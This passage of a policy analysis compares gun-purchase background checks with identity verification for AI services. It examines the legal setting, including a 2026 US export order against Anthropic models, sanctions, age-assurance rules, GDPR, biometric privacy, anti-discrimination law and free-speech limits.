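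The federal check also burdens some eligible buyers. The FBI labelled 68 of the denials it overturned in 2023 "ICE Subject U.S. Citizen". ICE is the immigration enforcement agency, so these buyers were apparently citizens wrongly marked as ineligible in immigration records. The number is small, but such mistakes probably affect mostly naturalised citizens and others with family ties abroad.

A state could learn much more by publishing how many applications are filed, refused and abandoned, broken down by race, income and distance from the nearest office. It could also try evening appointments or waive the fee in some counties, then see whether more eligible people applied. An AI company with a verified tier could publish similar figures, though it would first have to decide whether to ask applicants about their race or income.

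### How a gun sale differs from an AI request

A gun sale is a single, visible event, and the law requires a check every time. An AI service has to infer which of its millions of requests are dangerous. The classifier in the earlier worked example flagged 90% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones, whereas a gun dealer checks 100% of both.

A dealer's background check happens when someone tries to buy a gun, much as an AI service might check identity when a user makes a risky request. But dealer checks and permit requirements apply to every buyer they cover, as a signup check applies to every new user. The gun studies therefore can't show what happens when a service checks only people who look risky.

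The FBI searches for records that legally bar somebody from having a gun, such as a felony conviction. An AI service can look for sanctioned people and customers it has banned, but there is no official list of people who shouldn't use AI. A better search of criminal records, which is probably one of the strengths of permits, would therefore help an AI service less. A felony conviction for assault is little help in predicting whether someone will write malware, and many capable attackers have no record.

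A gun dealer cannot see what a buyer does with the gun after the sale, but an AI service can keep monitoring a user it has approved. A thorough check beforehand may therefore matter more for guns than for AI, at least where the service's classifiers work reasonably well. The exception is a capability so dangerous that a single answer could do serious damage.

The 18% fall in gun homicides can't replace the earlier assumption that an identity check stops half of the malicious users who face it either, because it doesn't mean that permits stopped 18% of dangerous buyers. Some may have used an old gun or bought one illegally, and others may have changed their minds.

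The ways around the check are more similar. Someone who can't pass a dealer's check may buy from a private seller, just as someone rejected by an AI company can turn to a reseller or an open-weight model. The experience of Washington and Colorado suggests that extending a rule to these alternatives achieves little if sellers ignore it. Stopping people from running a model they have already downloaded would be harder still. An application that requires references might put off straw users more than a selfie would, as a visit to the sheriff might put off straw purchasers, but nobody has tested this for AI.

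AI companies also face a version of the default-proceed problem. If a check on a flagged request takes too long, the service must either release the answer or keep the user waiting. It could reasonably release the answer after a minute if the request is to reorganise old code. It should wait for the result if the request is for a working exploit against a live server, because nobody can recover an answer the way ATF can sometimes recover a gun.

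## What the law requires and what it limits

Some laws make it risky for an AI company to serve people it hasn't identified, while others make it risky to collect identity documents without a good reason. The fullest example of this conflict so far is from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from all users, partly because it could not tell which of them were foreign.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

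Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm US Eastern time that Friday, it received a Commerce Department letter telling it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The department gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, and left its other models running.

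The order was technically a requirement that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department used an "is-informed letter", which lets it impose such a requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used these letters mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

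Americans lost access too, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gave the reason only as "to ensure compliance". Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that users were not asked their nationality when they registered and could easily disguise their location with a VPN. On 30 June Anthropic gave much the same explanation, saying that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

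The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

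### How an answer inside the United States could be an export

US export law covers some transfers that take place entirely inside the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows an Indian engineer on a work visa how to make a controlled chip, the law treats this as sending the instructions to India, so the company needs a licence if sending them there would need one.

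People with a US green card, refugee status or asylum status do not count as "foreign" under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, older guidance that remains on its website. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British. If someone's status is uncertain, the Bureau looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

It is far from clear that using a chatbot falls under the deemed export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic hasn't released the technology to Fable users, because they never see the model's weights or source code. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by training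 on its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But this takes a lot of work, as reverse engineering does, and the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a deemed export.

The June letter named the models themselves, but another theory is that an individual answer might be controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could arguably include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. If so, Anthropic would need to know who was asking only when a request was likely to produce such an answer, which would favour checking identity at that point.

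Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give the Bureau power over such use, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case ended without settling whether the order was lawful, so a company planning its identity checks has to allow for another such order.

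### Whether signup checks would have kept Americans online

If Anthropic had verified every user at signup, it might have been able to keep some of them connected, depending on which document each person had shown.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| US passport | The holder is a US national | Who is using the account now |
| US driving licence | Name, date of birth, usually an address | Whether the holder is a citizen, a permanent resident or a temporary visitor |
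| Foreign passport | Citizenship of another country | Whether the holder also has US citizenship, a green card or asylum |
| US green card | Permanent residency | Whether the holder still has that status |

Driving licences are the biggest difficulty, because many Americans would use one. Even a REAL ID, a licence that meets federal security standards, does not prove citizenship. States can issue one to certain noncitizens with lawful status, according to Biometric Update's *REAL ID can't be used to confirm US citizenship*. Reason's *DHS Official Testifies ICE Agents Can't Trust REAL IDs* (2026) quotes a Homeland Security official, who wrote in a court filing that a REAL ID "can be unreliable to confirm U.S. citizenship". The government would therefore have had trouble arguing that Anthropic should rely on REAL IDs to confirm citizenship.

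Suppose a service has 100 million users, 20 million of them US citizens or permanent residents, and half of those 20 million verified with a US passport or green card. Under an order like June's, the service could keep those ten million people connected. The other ten million citizens and residents would lose access until they supplied better evidence, and the 80 million foreign users would lose it whatever evidence they supplied. The service would have had to collect documents from all 100 million users, and keep a record of each person's nationality after deleting the image, to spare ten million people an 18-day interruption.

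A service could instead wait for an order before asking users for proof. It would still have to shut the model down on the first evening, but it could readmit people as they verified. Users who didn't want to show a passport could switch to another model. Waiting seems better for a chatbot, unless such orders become common or a short interruption would do serious damage.

Either plan is harder to apply to business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may have built a controlled model into internal tools or automated agents, which its foreign staff use without logging in to Claude. Checking the person who opened the account would reveal nothing about those employees. R Street notes that the order did not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

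The exemption of 26 June avoided these problems because it depended on the organisation, so a bank on the list did not have to sort its engineers by passport. It worked much like a verified tier, since the government could approve a list of institutions with a clear reason to use Mythos. It may also have addressed the government's concerns better. Semafor reported that US officials worried about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, and checking its employees' passports wouldn't have revealed those links.

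### Sanctions

Sanctions give AI companies a more lasting reason to know their users. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) bars Americans and US companies from dealing with people on its lists, and country-wide sanctions typically ban exporting services to the country, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control*. A company can be liable even if it didn't know a customer was in a sanctioned country.

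No general rule requires a company to check passports. OFAC (2002) told banks that its basic requirement was that they not violate the sanctions, and that no single compliance programme would suit them all. OFAC also "strongly encourages" organisations in general to adopt a risk-based programme. An AI company can therefore choose its own methods, but it is liable if they fail to prevent a violation.

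A recent settlement shows why a check at signup isn't enough. In July 2025, Interactive Brokers, an online broker, agreed to pay $11.8 million to settle alleged sanctions violations (OFAC, 2025). It had served more than 200 account holders in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. According to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Fines Investment Broker Millions for Alleged Sanctions Violations* (2025), many had given identity information that placed them elsewhere, but their IP addresses and other evidence showed where they were.

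TradeStation, another broker, had more safeguards. According to OFAC, it checked customers' identity and residence when they joined, compared their names with the sanctions list daily, and used two tools to block logins from sanctioned places. Both tools failed. One checked the address of the company's own US server instead of the user's, and an employee forgot to turn the other back on after a software update (Willkie, 2026). The company settled 481 apparent violations for $1,110,661 (KPMG, *U.S. OFAC announces $1.1 million settlement with online brokerage firm*, 2026).

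These rules also apply to companies outside traditional banking. DLA Piper (2026) describes a $750,000 settlement with ShapeShift, a digital asset exchange that had no sanctions programme. In another case, support staff repeatedly advised customers to use VPNs to get around a location block.

Sanctions give an AI service reason to collect a user's name and location before taking payment, and to check both again while the account is active. The service needs a name to compare the user with the sanctions list, but a billing record may supply it. Free accounts are harder to screen because a throwaway email address reveals almost nothing about the user. It is also uncertain how far sanctions can restrict a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review notes that the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's outputs.

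### Age-assurance laws

Laws that protect children require some services to check a user's age, usually before the user sees restricted material. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods such as a photo ID matched to a selfie, an age estimate from the face, and a credit card check. The Act covers services where users share content, search services, and publishers of pornography, including AI-generated pornography. A chatbot that fits none of these categories may fall outside the Act.

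A Texas law requires websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. The sites may not keep the identifying information afterwards. A general chatbot is unlikely to reach one third, but one built for sexual roleplay might. The rule is awkward to apply to chatbots, though, because it was written for a fixed collection of pages and chatbots generate their answers on request.

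California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes an earlier and less intrusive approach. Operating systems must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device, and then tell apps which age group the user is in. An AI company would get an age group for every user of its app without seeing an ID, but some of those age groups would be wrong because the person setting up the device doesn't have to prove the answer.

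None of these laws requires a service to learn an adult's name. The UK and Texas rules also allow a service to check age only when someone requests adult material, as long as it does so before providing it. A company that cites age laws as its reason for requiring everyone's passport at signup is usually asking for more than those laws require.

### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies based in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. UK law is very similar. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It must also delete the data once it no longer needs it.

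Requiring every user to verify their identity at signup is hard to defend for ordinary chat. A regulator would probably ask why the company needs a passport from someone who wants a poem translated, and whether a less intrusive measure would work. The company could more easily justify checking someone who wants to build exploits. But checking identity only at a risky request may not be the most private option, because the service must also justify scanning conversations to decide whom to check.

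Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a basis for processing personal data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. If the US government repeated its June order, Anthropic could not use the order as its legal basis for asking a user in Lyon for a passport. It would need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's, and would have to show that asking was necessary. It might not be, since the order would exclude nearly everyone in France anyway.

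The selfie is subject to stricter rules than the passport. A photograph becomes biometric data when software measures the face to confirm who someone is. The GDPR prohibits this use of a photograph unless an exception applies. For a private company, the most likely exception is explicit consent, which the user must give freely.

Consent at signup may not be freely given if refusing means losing the whole service. Consent is easier to defend if refusing means losing only an advanced capability, and especially if a human can compare the face and document instead. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new exception for checks where the biometric data stays under the user's sole control. The exception might cover a service that matches the face on the user's phone, but probably not one that sends the selfie to a company such as Persona.

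The GDPR also limits decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as with explicit consent, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score could be such a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI company might not avoid the rule by having a vendor do the face match. A classifier's flags could also fall under the rule.

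It is unsettled which chatbot decisions count as having a significant effect. Sending one question to a weaker model almost certainly doesn't count, but banning a freelance programmer from the tool she uses for all her work might. If it does, OpenAI's policy that nobody can manually override a failed check would be hard to reconcile with the right to human intervention. The UK has loosened its version of this rule but kept tighter limits on decisions based on biometric and other sensitive data.

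Later checks are therefore easier to justify under European law, but only if the consequences are mild. A company that asks for ID later and then automatically closes the whole account could face a stronger complaint than one that turns the same person away at signup.

### Biometric privacy in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies to private companies that collect certain biometric data, including scans of face geometry. Before the scan, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must also get a written release, which since 2024 can be signed electronically. The company must publish a deletion schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

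People can sue without showing that the scan harmed them. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same method, so total damages now depend mainly on how many people the company scans.

Suppose a service has a million users in Illinois and its verification page negligently omits the required notice. It could owe up to $1 billion if it scanned everyone at signup, but only up to $10 million if it scanned just the 1% whom a classifier flagged. A company that follows the notice rules owes nothing in either case, but a lawyer would still have a strong reason to prefer scanning fewer people.

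The Act exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law. A bank can therefore collect selfies from its Illinois customers without the risk an AI company would face, which is another reason to be cautious about copying bank practice.

### Discrimination

An identity check can discriminate deliberately, by treating people differently because of their nationality or race, or unintentionally, because the software works worse for some groups. US law is mainly suited to addressing deliberate discrimination. A federal civil rights law from 1866 forbids intentional racial discrimination in contracts, but courts have disagreed about how far it protects noncitizens from discrimination by private companies.

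California's Unruh Act goes further. It applies to all kinds of businesses, including online ones, and bars discrimination based on national origin, citizenship or immigration status. An AI company that banned Russian citizens living legally in California, without some other reason, would risk a lawsuit. The Act lets businesses check immigration status and act on the result where federal law requires it. The June order might have met that condition while it was in force, but it would not have excused a company that kept excluding foreigners afterwards.

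Software that wrongly rejects more Black users is harder to challenge under these laws, because a plaintiff usually has to show intent to discriminate. The UK's Equality Act 2010 is stricter. If a practice puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, the service provider may have to show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The timing of an identity check affects how easily a company can justify it. A company can more easily defend an imperfect face match that guards a dangerous capability than one that guards a homework helper. But a later check combines the errors of the classifier that triggers it with those of the face match, and the company may have to explain both. Waiting still has one legal advantage, because it is hard to accuse a company of excluding people over their nationality if it never collected that information.

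### Free speech limits on US governments

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so Anthropic may ask every user for a passport without raising a constitutional question. That question would arise if Congress or a state ordered Anthropic to ask.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law 6–3. The majority reasoned that states may keep sexual material from minors and that checking age is an ordinary way to do it, so the burden on adults was incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny, under which the state must generally show that nothing less restrictive would work as well.

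*Paxton* is too narrow to support mandatory ID checks for all chatbot users, because the Texas law concerned material that minors have no constitutional right to see. Chatbots also answer questions about elections, religion and cancer, which both adults and minors have a right to read about. A law requiring ID from every user would burden access to all of that, and a court could well apply strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous speech, notably in a 1995 case about unsigned political leaflets.

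A law requiring identity checks at the time of a request has a different weakness, which is that it may deter people from asking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court thought people would be afraid to put their names to such a request. A law that made users identify themselves before reading an answer on a sensitive political subject would raise a similar problem. A law that covered only working exploits or methods for growing pathogens would be easier to defend, because the danger is greater and the answers have less to do with public debate.

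Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Even if chatbot output isn't speech, users may have their own right to receive information.

### AI-specific laws

No AI-specific law in force in the EU, the United States, the UK or China appears to require an identity check because a model's capabilities are dangerous. China does require one, but as part of its general real-name system.

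| Place | Main rules in force | Duty to identify users |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks | None; a voluntary code mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard |
| United States | No federal statute on frontier models; California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | None for chatbot users |
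| UK | No statute on frontier models | None |
| China | Rules on AI-generated content | Real identity, whatever the model can do |

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic, created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to work with the government on new models, according to Mayer Brown. The US rule on remote access to chips applies to data centres' customers and does not require chatbot companies to identify their users.

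A general duty to reduce risk could still lead to identity checks. A developer covered by the AI Act might decide that it cannot safely offer a cyber model to anonymous users, and comply by limiting access to verified users. It could also refuse the dangerous requests or withhold the model. The Act leaves that choice to the developer, although the European Commission can challenge measures it considers inadequate.

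In California, a voluntary identity check can become legally binding. A large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises to verify everyone who gets access to a cyber model, skipping the check for an important customer could break the law. The penalty gives the public some assurance that companies will keep such promises, but it may also discourage companies from making them.
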